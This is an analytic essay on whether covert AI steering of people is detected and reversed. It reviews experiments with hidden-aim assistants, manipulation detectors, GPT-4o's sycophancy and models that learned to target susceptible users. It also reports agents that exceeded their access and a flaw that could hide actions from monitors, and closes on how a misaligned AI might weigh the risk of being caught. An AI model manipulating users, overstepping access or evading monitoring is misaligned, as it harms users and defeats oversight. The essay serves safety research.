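*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 233 people. Each participant considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one good and three harmful. One of the harmful products was cheap at first but had recurring fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

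Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One group had an assistant that tried to help them. A second group had one with a secret instruction to steer them toward a particular harmful option. A third group had one with the same kind of secret instruction and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

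| Result | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option (purchases) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option (emotional problems) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the assistant helpful (purchases) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful (emotional problems) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (purchases) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
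| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (emotional problems) | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives different purchase figures, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim, but the gap is large in both sections.

Most people thought the manipulative assistants were helpful. The list of tactics did not lead more people to switch to harmful options, but it roughly doubled the share who became suspicious when the subject was a purchase. People may therefore recognize pressure more easily than they recognize an assistant's aim. The problems were imaginary, and people might be more careful when their own savings are at risk.

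Some participants may also have had suspicions they didn't mention, because Sabour and colleagues never asked about hidden motives. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did ask. They randomly marked a fifth of a book catalog as sponsored and had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. Someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. With a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of the chatbot's users reported any bias afterward.

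In another group, the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing. The share who reported bias fell to 14.6%, and the share who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%. Hiding the promotion halved its effect, measured against the 20% expected by chance, and reduced reports of bias by about a third. This supports the skeptics' view that an AI must give up some influence to stay hidden, but the hidden version still doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

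The few users who noticed were usually right. When the chatbot promoted books without hiding it, about 80% of the books they named as favored were sponsored. A developer who collected such reports would have good evidence, even though more than three-quarters of users had nothing to report.

### Opinions and writing assistants

A shopper can compare prices and reviews, but there is no similar check on an opinion about the death penalty. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether people notice a slant in a writing assistant. They asked 2,582 people to write short essays, many of them with a program that suggested how to continue. The experiment extended *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues,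 2023), which had found that such suggestions changed what people wrote and what they said they believed.

In the first part of the new experiment, the suggestions favored standardized testing in schools. People who saw them ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect. About 30% of users accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too.

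In the second part, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved toward the assistant's slant. Most people said the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most firmly denied that it had influenced them. Warning some people about the bias before they wrote, and telling others immediately afterward, did not reduce the shift. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shift may have faded within weeks.

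*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why people miss this kind of influence. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, which would make people feel in control. But like the minister with the slanted briefing, they could judge only the ideas they were offered, and the assistant chose those.

People notice some kinds of influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI used participants' personal information to argue for its ranking of stocks. Participants noticed the personalization without being told, and acknowledged that it had affected them. They found it harder to notice when the AI adapted only its style. A slant may also be harder to notice than personal details in the text, because it can consist of leaving facts out.

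Being on guard does not always help either. In the deception games Gausen described, people had an incentive to keep a secret if their partner was an AI, yet AI systems were better than humans at getting it out of them.

### Whether effective steering is also obvious steering

An early test suggested that steering strong enough to change people's decisions would also be noticed. In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), people made fictional business decisions with help from models, some of which tried to mislead them. Only the most aggressive model had a measurable effect, and it also made people more suspicious. Many participants noticed what it was doing or found out when they checked its work.

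Newer results are less reassuring. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and for some participants also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

In conversations about public policy, the model used tactics such as scare stories and guilt trips in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. Both versions changed people's views more often than one-sided information cards did. Someone watching for these tactics would have caught the version told to use them much more easily, even though Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two changed people's views.

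On health questions, by contrast, people changed sides more often only when the model had instructions to use the tactics. Influence and concealment therefore seem to trade off on some subjects but not others, so it is risky to assume that a model that never sounds manipulative has no effect.

### The undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Unlike the participants in these experiments, members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView did not know they were in a study. People post an opinion on the forum and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments there without disclosing that AI had written them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of these comments from 1,515 discussions, on subjects ranging from public transport to Costco's chicken.

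Some of the comments drew on AI models' guesses about a member's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, based on the member's earlier posts. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity or experience, such as being a professional or having been through a trauma. Members can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account.

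The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it. They wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told members on 26 April. According to the timeline in *How Far Did They Go?*, the posting had already ended when people objected, although the paper's abstract describes the experiment as halted after a backlash.

Members and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people who had not consented. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers' draft paper was taken offline, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

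These members enjoy picking arguments apart, yet AI-written comments still appeared among them for four months. It is unclear how much longer the experiment could have continued if the researchers had said nothing. But the accounts replied to whatever people posted, so they weren't promoting a single cause that anyone could spot. A campaign to weaken one bill would have had to keep returning to the same subject.

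Jaidka and Ahmed compared the AI-written comments with counterarguments that people had written on the same forum. As a group, the AI-written comments were distinctive because they appealed to authority more often, disagreed more sharply and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. But the comparison was possible only because Reddit had allowed the moderators to release a list of the AI-written comments.

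### What software notices

If people miss most steering, a program that reads the conversation might catch more of it. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) tested this in a small hackathon project, *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*. They told some AI assistants to help users and others to lead them toward bad decisions. Language models played the users, who faced eight kinds of decision. A detector, also a language model, then analyzed the intentions behind each conversation and classified the assistant as manipulative or not.

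The detector flagged almost no helpful assistants as manipulative, but it missed 73% of the manipulative ones. Pi and colleagues then had it give a score from 0 to 10 and used 2 as the threshold for manipulation, which reduced the share it missed to 20%. The detector did best on financial decisions, perhaps because misleading claims about investments are easier to recognize than bad advice about friendships.

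Lowering the threshold usually produces more false alarms, which matter more as the number of conversations grows. Suppose a developer checks a million conversations, 100 of which are manipulative. A detector that misses 73% of them and never raises a false alarm finds 27, and staff can take every one seriously. A second detector misses only 20% and finds 80, but it also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations, so those 80 are mixed in with about 10,000 false alarms. The minister's staff would probably prefer the second detector, because 1% of 200 conversations is only two false alarms.

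A small test can't establish that a detector never raises false alarms. A detector that raises none in 300 ordinary conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 1%, which would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a detector with 150 participants, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Each participant received 28 messages from the chatbot, ten of which the researchers had scripted to be manipulative, for example by flattering the user or favoring a brand. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% flagged none of the ten.

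For some participants, a separate model checked the messages as they arrived, and a cartoon dog barked when the model detected something. On average, it missed about 1.3 of the ten scripted messages and raised about 4.4 false alarms on the other 18. These counts are approximate because the chatbot did not always follow the script.

The warnings helped even with this many errors. People without warnings followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7% for those who saw warnings they could dismiss. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more than its neighbor and had worse reviews. Half of the people without warnings chose it, but only 13% of those with dismissible warnings did. People who had to write a reply to each warning followed 63% of the recommendations, which was not clearly different from the rate in either of the other groups.

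The people who resisted did not flag more messages or report noticing more manipulation, so someone can be steered less without realizing there was anything to resist. This is good for that person, but the developer gets no report to investigate.

These warnings worked while the ones about biased writing assistants failed, possibly because these appeared alongside the suspicious message. Williams-Ceci had wondered whether such timing would help. But the warnings might help less with political opinions, which are harder to check than a hotel's price. Warnings that appear on a quarter of ordinary messages might also put people off good advice, or people might learn to ignore them.

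### Why a poll would miss a small shift

Researchers could also look for the combined effect of many conversations on public opinion. Whether they would find it depends on its size.

Suppose they compare two equally large groups, one that uses a chatbot and one that doesn't, on a question where opinion is split about evenly. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of finding a real one. If the real difference is *d*, written as a fraction, so that one percentage point is 0.01, the number of people they need in each group is about

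3.92 / *d*².

The formula follows from how much two groups differ by chance. With *n* people in each group and opinion near 50%, the standard error of the difference, which measures its typical random variation, is √(0.5/*n*). The real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to meet both conditions, which is 1.96 for the 5% risk plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. Solving *d* = 2.8 × √(0.5/*n*) for *n* gives 3.92/*d*².

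| Real difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 390 |
| 5 points | About 1,570 |
| 1 point | About 39,200 |
| 0.1 points (one person in a thousand) | About 3.9 million |

Opinion polls often survey about 1,000 people. If support for a bill really falls by one point between two polls of that size, the chance that they show a statistically significant change is only about 7%, barely more than the 5% chance if support had stayed the same.

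Researchers could compare the average of 40 polls from before the shift with the average of 40 from after it. But polls also have errors that don't shrink as more people answer. If people who dislike the bill become slightly less willing to talk to pollsters, support can appear to rise by a point when nobody has changed their mind.

### Why attribution is harder still

Even a perfect poll would show only that opinion had changed. To attribute the change to a chatbot, researchers need to know what people would have thought without it. The best way to find out is to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, but this is impossible if everyone uses it. Researchers could still compare opinion before and after the chatbot's release, but other influences will have changed too.

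People who avoid chatbots are a poor comparison group because they probably differ from users in age, education and interest in technology. They also talk to users and read articles that journalists wrote with a chatbot's help. If the slant reaches them this way, their opinions move too, and the difference between the groups understates the chatbot's effect. If both groups shifted equally, say by three points, the comparison would show no effect.

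The developer could do better by giving randomly chosen users a corrected version and later asking both them and a group who kept the original for their opinions. A developer like OpenAI, with more than a billion users, could easily find 39,200 people for each group. But it would first have to suspect a slant on this question and know how to correct it.

### Testing the answers directly

Measuring what a model writes is much easier than measuring what its readers come to believe. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested whether language models change the opinions in people's posts on contested topics when asked to improve the posts. One model's edits introduced a statistically significant bias on every topic, against atheism and in favor of all the others. Other models gave broadly similar results, with a few exceptions.

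To check that they were measuring real opinions, the researchers also told the model to take various political viewpoints. As the instructions became more conservative, the bias in favor of abortion weakened and then reversed, as it should have.

For comparison, suppose a public chatbot favors the weak version of the minister's bill in 55% of its answers, while a fair chatbot would favor it in 50%. By the same formula, testers would need about 1,570 answers from each to detect the difference, which a program could collect in an afternoon. If the slant changes the mind of one reader in a thousand, a survey would need 3.9 million people in each group to detect the effect.

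Surveys need so many more people because most readers ignore the slant, and the rest have many other reasons for their opinions. Testing the answers also mostly solves the attribution problem, since the testers know which model wrote them.

However, testers have to choose the right question. A chatbot might be fair about every well-known controversy but slanted on how a regulator should test AI models, which few people would think to check. Testers also have to agree on what is fair, as with the minister's assistant. Their test accounts may also lack a regular user's history.

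Finding a slant does not show that the model is misaligned. The models that made posts more favorable on nearly every topic may have learned to write in a positive tone. But a developer can correct a slant without knowing what caused it.

### When many conversations make discovery likely

A system that steers millions of people has to do it in millions of conversations, and any of them might expose it. Let *p* be the chance that one conversation leads someone to discover the steering, and *n* the number of conversations. The chance that a single conversation passes without discovery is 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one discovery is

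1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| | Minister's assistant | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 200 | 1 million |
| Chance of discovery in each | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average number of discoveries | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | About 87% | Over 99.9% |

In this hypothetical example, a conversation with the minister is a thousand times more likely to expose the steering than a conversation with the public chatbot, yet the chatbot's steering is more likely to be discovered overall. Spreading influence across many conversations therefore doesn't necessarily hide it. Anthropic's argument that a misaligned model would probably be caught after several attempts relies on the same reasoning. But the result depends on two assumptions, either of which can be wrong.

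One assumption is that someone can recognize the steering from a single conversation. This is true if the chatbot invents a study or praises the worse of two hotels. It was also true of the excessively flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI later withdrew. But suppose the chatbot gives only answers that a fair chatbot might also give, and favors the weak bill a little too often. No single answer is evidence of steering, so *p* is zero. The chance of discovery then remains zero after a million conversations, unless someone compares the answers with one another.

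Even when some users recognize steering, their reports may be lost among mistaken complaints. Suppose that in every million conversations, ten users correctly report a slant and about 1,000 complain of bias in fair answers. The developer receives about 1,010 complaints instead of 1,000. That total would normally vary by about 30 between one batch of a million conversations and the next, so nobody would notice the extra ten by counting. Someone would have to read the complaints and recognize which ones were right.

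The other assumption is that the chances are independent, so that one user's failure to notice doesn't change the chance that the next user will. This fails if all users share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the slant depends on a fact no user knows, so that nobody can discover it, and a 30% chance that each conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing it. After a million conversations, the chance of discovery is about 30%, and further conversations hardly raise it. If the conversations had the same average chance of discovery but were independent, the figure would be about 95%.

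The minister's 200 conversations are even less independent, because the same person has all of them. If she trusts the assistant after the first 50, she will probably read the next 50 less critically, as Rushing predicts. In that case, the 87% is too high.

Once people discover steering in one conversation, they are also more likely to discover it in others, provided that they save the conversations and have somewhere to report them. If one user posts a strange answer online, thousands of others can ask the same question and compare the results. A minister who is suspicious of one briefing can reread the previous 50.

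### When a model steers only some of its users

The calculations so far treat all users alike, but a model may steer only those who are easiest to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Some of these users were susceptible to manipulation, meaning that they rewarded it with good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

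These models learned to manipulate people because training rewarded approval, which manipulation sometimes earned. Nobody had given them a secret aim. Extra safety training and using another model to screen the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

A small test could easily miss behavior like this. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who imitates 20 randomly chosen users has about a 33% chance of including at least one of them. With 150 users, the chance is about 95%. The tester would still have to look at individual conversations, because an average over all of them would look almost normal.

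Average public opinion moves by one point whether 2% of people each move by 50 points or everybody moves by one. But friends and relatives may notice when someone moves by 50 points, so targeting can make individual cases easier to find.

Studies of real people also find that susceptibility varies. In the stock experiment, people who rated their own expertise lower moved more toward the AI's ranking. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow manipulative recommendations and less likely to say they had noticed any manipulation. The Google DeepMind study found large differences between countries, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. A model that passed a test with American volunteers could therefore affect people elsewhere quite differently.

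### Patterns in real conversations

Anthropic has looked for harmful influence in ordinary use of Claude. *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools designed to protect users' privacy to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could distort people's view of reality, lead them to value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. In some, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages, which users seemed to send word for word.

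Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. They also became more frequent over the period studied. They would barely change an average over all conversations, but even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

Users rated these conversations higher than others, so a developer that relied on complaints or low ratings to find harmful influence would probably miss it. The repeated-attempt calculation would fail here too, because the people best placed to report a problem were often pleased with the answer.

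The researchers could measure only the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what someone did afterward. They found no evidence of a plan by Claude, and users often asked for the reassurance or scripts they received. Still, the study shows that a developer can find a pattern that occurs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But a faint slant about one bill would not have matched any of the categories in the search.

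## What happens after the influence is discovered

A developer that finds a slant in its model still has to stop it and undo its effects, and may succeed at only one. Discovery may also set the AI back a great deal or very little.

The closest real case of a developer stopping an unwanted influence on a whole population involved accidental influence by GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to in early 2025.

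### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please people even when it should have disagreed with them. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and sometimes supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's later, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that it fueled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

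OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training at once. One rewarded the kind of reply that users marked with a thumbs-up, which people sometimes give simply because a reply agrees with them. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The model did well on stored sets of test questions. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to reveal a model that was bad for ordinary ones. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users', and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. None of the tests specifically measured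 sycophancy, even though avoiding it was part of OpenAI's guidelines for the model. OpenAI gave the test scores and A/B results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in it, and those ratings had also helped train the model to flatter people. The flattery won more approval, so it looked like an improvement. To detect unwelcome influence, a developer needs at least one measure that the influence doesn't improve.

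Users complained within days. OpenAI spent the weekend studying their feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

Stopping the source was therefore easy, but it helped that the flattery was obvious and that OpenAI had a recent version of the model without it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If a faint political slant had entered with the first of these and nobody had noticed until the fifth, going back one version would not have removed it. OpenAI would have had to restore a much older model or train the slant out.

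Finding the cause of the flattery was harder than finding its source. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt during the episode and again after the rollback, and looked for changes that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt as an emergency fix, so some of the differences he found may have been part of that fix. In its own account, OpenAI mainly blames the training.

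Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Whether the update made GPT-4o misaligned depends on whether a tendency to please people counts as a goal. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to gain influence or hide what it was doing.

### Why users wanted GPT-4o back

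OpenAI had much more trouble when it tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It was replacing an old product, not responding to a discovery that the model was steering anyone. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

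OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company used this feedback when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users set how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT should be. By late January 2026, 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February.

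Even that small share, 0.1%, would be 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million users on a given day. TechRadar (2026) reported that the second removal made some of them angry again. Others were building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Retiring a model from its best-known product does not necessarily take it out of use. OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4o through its API, which lets other companies build products on OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

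Removing GPT-4o in August was technically no harder than rolling back the flattering update in April, but some users loved the model, while many had disliked the update. OpenAI took about six months to retire GPT-4o for good, and by then it had built successors with some of the qualities those users missed.

Users of a misaligned chatbot might likewise protest its removal because they like the friendly assistant, even if they had never noticed its bias about a procurement bill. Their feedback could then push the developer to make the next model more like the old one. The August protests are only a rough guide, however, because OpenAI had not said that GPT-4o was secretly working against its users. Many might have accepted its removal if OpenAI had said so.

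### How far corrections undo the effects

The April rollback changed ChatGPT's later responses but did not help anyone who had already ended a friendship or left a job with the model's encouragement. Neither of OpenAI's statements from the time mentions contacting such people.

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem by giving people a false claim, correcting it, and measuring how much of the claim's influence remains. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020), Walter and Tukachinsky combined 32 such studies with 6,527 participants. They found that corrections do not, on average, remove the whole effect. The remaining correlation was −0.05, where zero would mean the correction had worked completely.

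That remaining effect is small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, about 54% of the people who saw a false claim and its correction would still be more misled than the average person who saw neither. If the correction had worked perfectly, the figure would be 50%. The result was only just statistically significant.

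However, Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. All three would apply to a trusted chatbot that had repeated a slant for a year. But corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim, so a developer could have the corrected chatbot explain its earlier mistake to the users who had received it.

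The evidence on correcting scientific misinformation is easy to misread. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined 205 results and concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this conclusion came from combining measures of how far a correction reduced belief in the false claim with measures of how much influence the claim still had afterward.

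Suppose people rate their belief in a claim at 40 out of 100. A false report raises this to 60, and a correction lowers it to 50. The correction has removed 10 points of the false report's influence, and 10 remain. If researchers count the remaining 10 points as negative and average the two figures, they get zero, even though the correction removed half of the effect.

In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defended combining the measures, partly because only 28% of the experiments had reported both. They had wanted to know whether corrections outweighed the misinformation that remained, and said they had never claimed that corrections do nothing. The effect of corrections alone was 0.39 standard deviations, which is modest but clearly above zero. They also saw signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which a correction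 failed, so the true figure may be lower.

The two sides therefore agree that corrections help and that some influence remains. But these experiments involve a specific false claim, which someone can refute. A chatbot that had merely emphasized one side of an issue would leave nothing so specific to correct. The developer could tell users that the answers had been biased, but when researchers told people this immediately after they had used a slanted writing assistant, their opinions did not move back. Giving users the arguments the chatbot had left out might work better.

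A correction also has to reach people. In the formula from the first section, *r* is the share of the effect that people reverse. For a chatbot, this is roughly the share of affected users who see the correction, multiplied by the share of the shift that it removes in each of them. If 40% see it and it removes half of their shift, *r* is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and 80% of the effect survives. Some of what survives would fade on its own, as some of the effect did in the month after the persuasion experiments.

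### How people react when they learn of interference

The common argument is that a strong backlash will follow when people learn that something has been steering them. The best available comparison may be foreign interference in elections, where an outsider also tries to influence a country's decisions for its own purposes. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020) tested how Americans react to such interference.

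*What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (Tomz and Weeks, 2019) describes a 2018 study in which 2,948 adults read about an imaginary presidential election in 2024. China, Turkey or Pakistan either stayed out of the election or helped one of the candidates, who then won. When the foreign country stayed out, only 5% disapproved of its behavior. The approximate figures below add the increases reported in the paper to this 5%.

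| What the foreign country did | Share who disapproved |
|---|---|
| Stayed out | 5% |
| Endorsed a candidate | 40% |
| Endorsed a candidate and made threats | 57% |
| Spread damaging but true information | 80% |
| Spread false information | 86% |
| Hacked into voting machines | 90% |
| Gave money to a candidate | 91% |

True information from a foreign country caused almost as much disapproval as lies. People seem to have objected mainly to the country taking part at all. If they feel the same way about AI, they would have little sympathy for a system that had steered a minister using only true statements.

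The reaction also depended heavily on who benefited. Disapproval among Democrats rose by 53 points when a foreign country endorsed the Republican and by 26 when it endorsed the Democrat. Republicans showed a similar double standard. Endorsements or threats on the Republican's behalf lowered Democrats' confidence in the result and in American democracy by 22 to 45 points, but the same help for their own candidate made hardly any difference. People were also more likely to want retaliation if the other party had benefited, although they rejected a military response in either case.

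Tomz and Weeks later studied candidates who ask for foreign help, whose position is closer to that of a leader who has relied on an AI. *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help to Win an Election?* describes these 2023 experiments. Even when there was no doubt about what the candidate had done, 73% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans preferred their own party's candidate. Voters were more forgiving when the help came from an ally such as Canada, when party leaders defended the candidate, or when the facts were in dispute. But some moderates and party members withdrew their support, which could change the result of a close election.

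These findings suggest that the backlash against a steered minister might be loud but reverse little. Her opponents would demand that parliament repeal the weak bill. Her supporters, many of whom wanted a weak bill anyway, could reply that she would have chosen it without the AI. That would be hard to disprove, and in Tomz and Weeks's experiments this kind of uncertainty made voters more lenient.

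The comparison is limited because participants read about imaginary events and knew which country was responsible, whereas people who learn of a slanted AI might not know its goal or which party it had helped. An AI that favored neither party might anger both. Exposure can also do harm. In the experiments, people lost faith in an election after learning of interference, whether or not it had changed any votes. News of a slanted chatbot could similarly make people distrust its accurate answers, including those about medicine or voting.

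### What exposure costs the AI

A developer can act against the AI directly, whatever the public does. OpenAI did so twice in 2026 after its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, did things nobody had authorized. The incidents involved computer systems rather than campaigns to change people's minds, but they show how a developer may treat its other models after one misbehaves.

The first halt followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an AI startup, in July. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites had also gone beyond their instructions during the summer. Some had found keys to Department of Education data, and others had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours later, the company said it had paused training of its latest models, according to the Los Angeles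 Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

OpenAI later explained that a single research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of all its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. NDTV dates the model's conduct to 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause would have begun around 20 September.

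During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the closed environments in which it trains its models. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company also barred its most advanced models from the internet during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

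A misaligned AI could lose its position everywhere because of a single mistake. Copies of a model have identical training, and related models often have similar training, so a developer that finds a fault in one has good reason to suspect the rest. Human agents rarely face this kind of collective penalty. When the FBI arrested Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, the agency did not suspend every analyst with a similar education.

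The reports describe the penalty as a halt to training, evaluation and internal use, and don't mention any withdrawal of the models that customers were already using. Withdrawing those would have been harder for OpenAI, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. Training resumed after 11 days, with the models given less access than before. OpenAI has said it expects to pause again as new problems appear. Each new pause could bring stricter limits, or the company could come to treat pauses as routine.

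Retraining would usually be worse than a pause for a model that wanted influence, because it might remove that aim. However, developers can only train out an aim if they understand what went wrong. If they correct only the slant they have found, the model could return to use with the same aim and its users' trust partly restored.

### Comparing the minister's assistant and the public chatbot

Suppose officials discover that the minister's AI assistant has been slanting her briefings. She can stop using it that day, and she has a strong reason to, since the scandal could force her out of office. Willy Brandt resigned as West German chancellor less than two weeks after police arrested his assistant as a spy. Whether she can reverse the decisions she based on those briefings depends mostly on timing. If the bill is still in committee, her staff can go back to the original papers, write a fair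 briefing and let her choose again. But if the bill became law a week before the discovery, repealing it would take a new majority.

Her department can at least list the decisions that relied on the assistant and review the most important ones first. If the assistant prepared 200 briefings and ten of them led to major decisions, a small team could reexamine all ten in a few weeks. This would not be enough if the assistant had also influenced her choice of advisers, because the reviewers might be people it had recommended.

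A developer that discovers a slant in a public chatbot has no such list. It may be able to find the conversations, but it can't tell which of a million readers changed their minds, or which of them then persuaded someone else. Most of these changes are not binding, though, because people can reconsider an opinion while they still have their votes and wages.

That advantage disappears if the slant has already decided a vote. Suppose a referendum passes by 10,000 votes, and investigators later estimate that a chatbot changed between 5,000 and 40,000 votes in favor. Each changed vote moves the margin by two, since one side loses a vote and the other gains it, so even 5,000 would account for the whole majority. A court might still hesitate to cancel the result, despite good evidence of steering, because nobody could identify the voters who were swayed. The decision would then be as hard to reverse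 as the minister's law, and there would be no single leader to hold responsible for it.

The public chatbot may also be harder to remove than the minister's assistant. An embarrassed minister can stop using her assistant without consulting anyone, while a popular chatbot has paying customers who may want it back. If the assistant and the chatbot are copies of the same model, however, a discovery about either could affect the other. A slanted briefing in one department could lead the developer to retrain the model that serves the whole public, and a complaint from an ordinary user could result in the minister losing her assistant.

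## How time horizon and the risk of being caught change the choice

A misaligned AI could lose its access to people because somebody caught it or because its developer released a better model. The chance of either happening grows over time. A slanted briefing before a vote could work within weeks, while moving public opinion on a bill might take years. People guarding against both kinds of influence need to know which one an AI would have more reason to try, and how their safeguards might change that.

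### A simple model

Suppose a plan needs *T* months to succeed. Each month there is a chance *h* that people detect it, and a chance *r* that the developer retires, retrains or replaces the model for some other reason. (In the earlier formula for reversal, *r* meant something different.) If these chances stay constant and don't affect each other, the plan survives to the end with probability

((1 − *h*)(1 − *r*))ᵀ.

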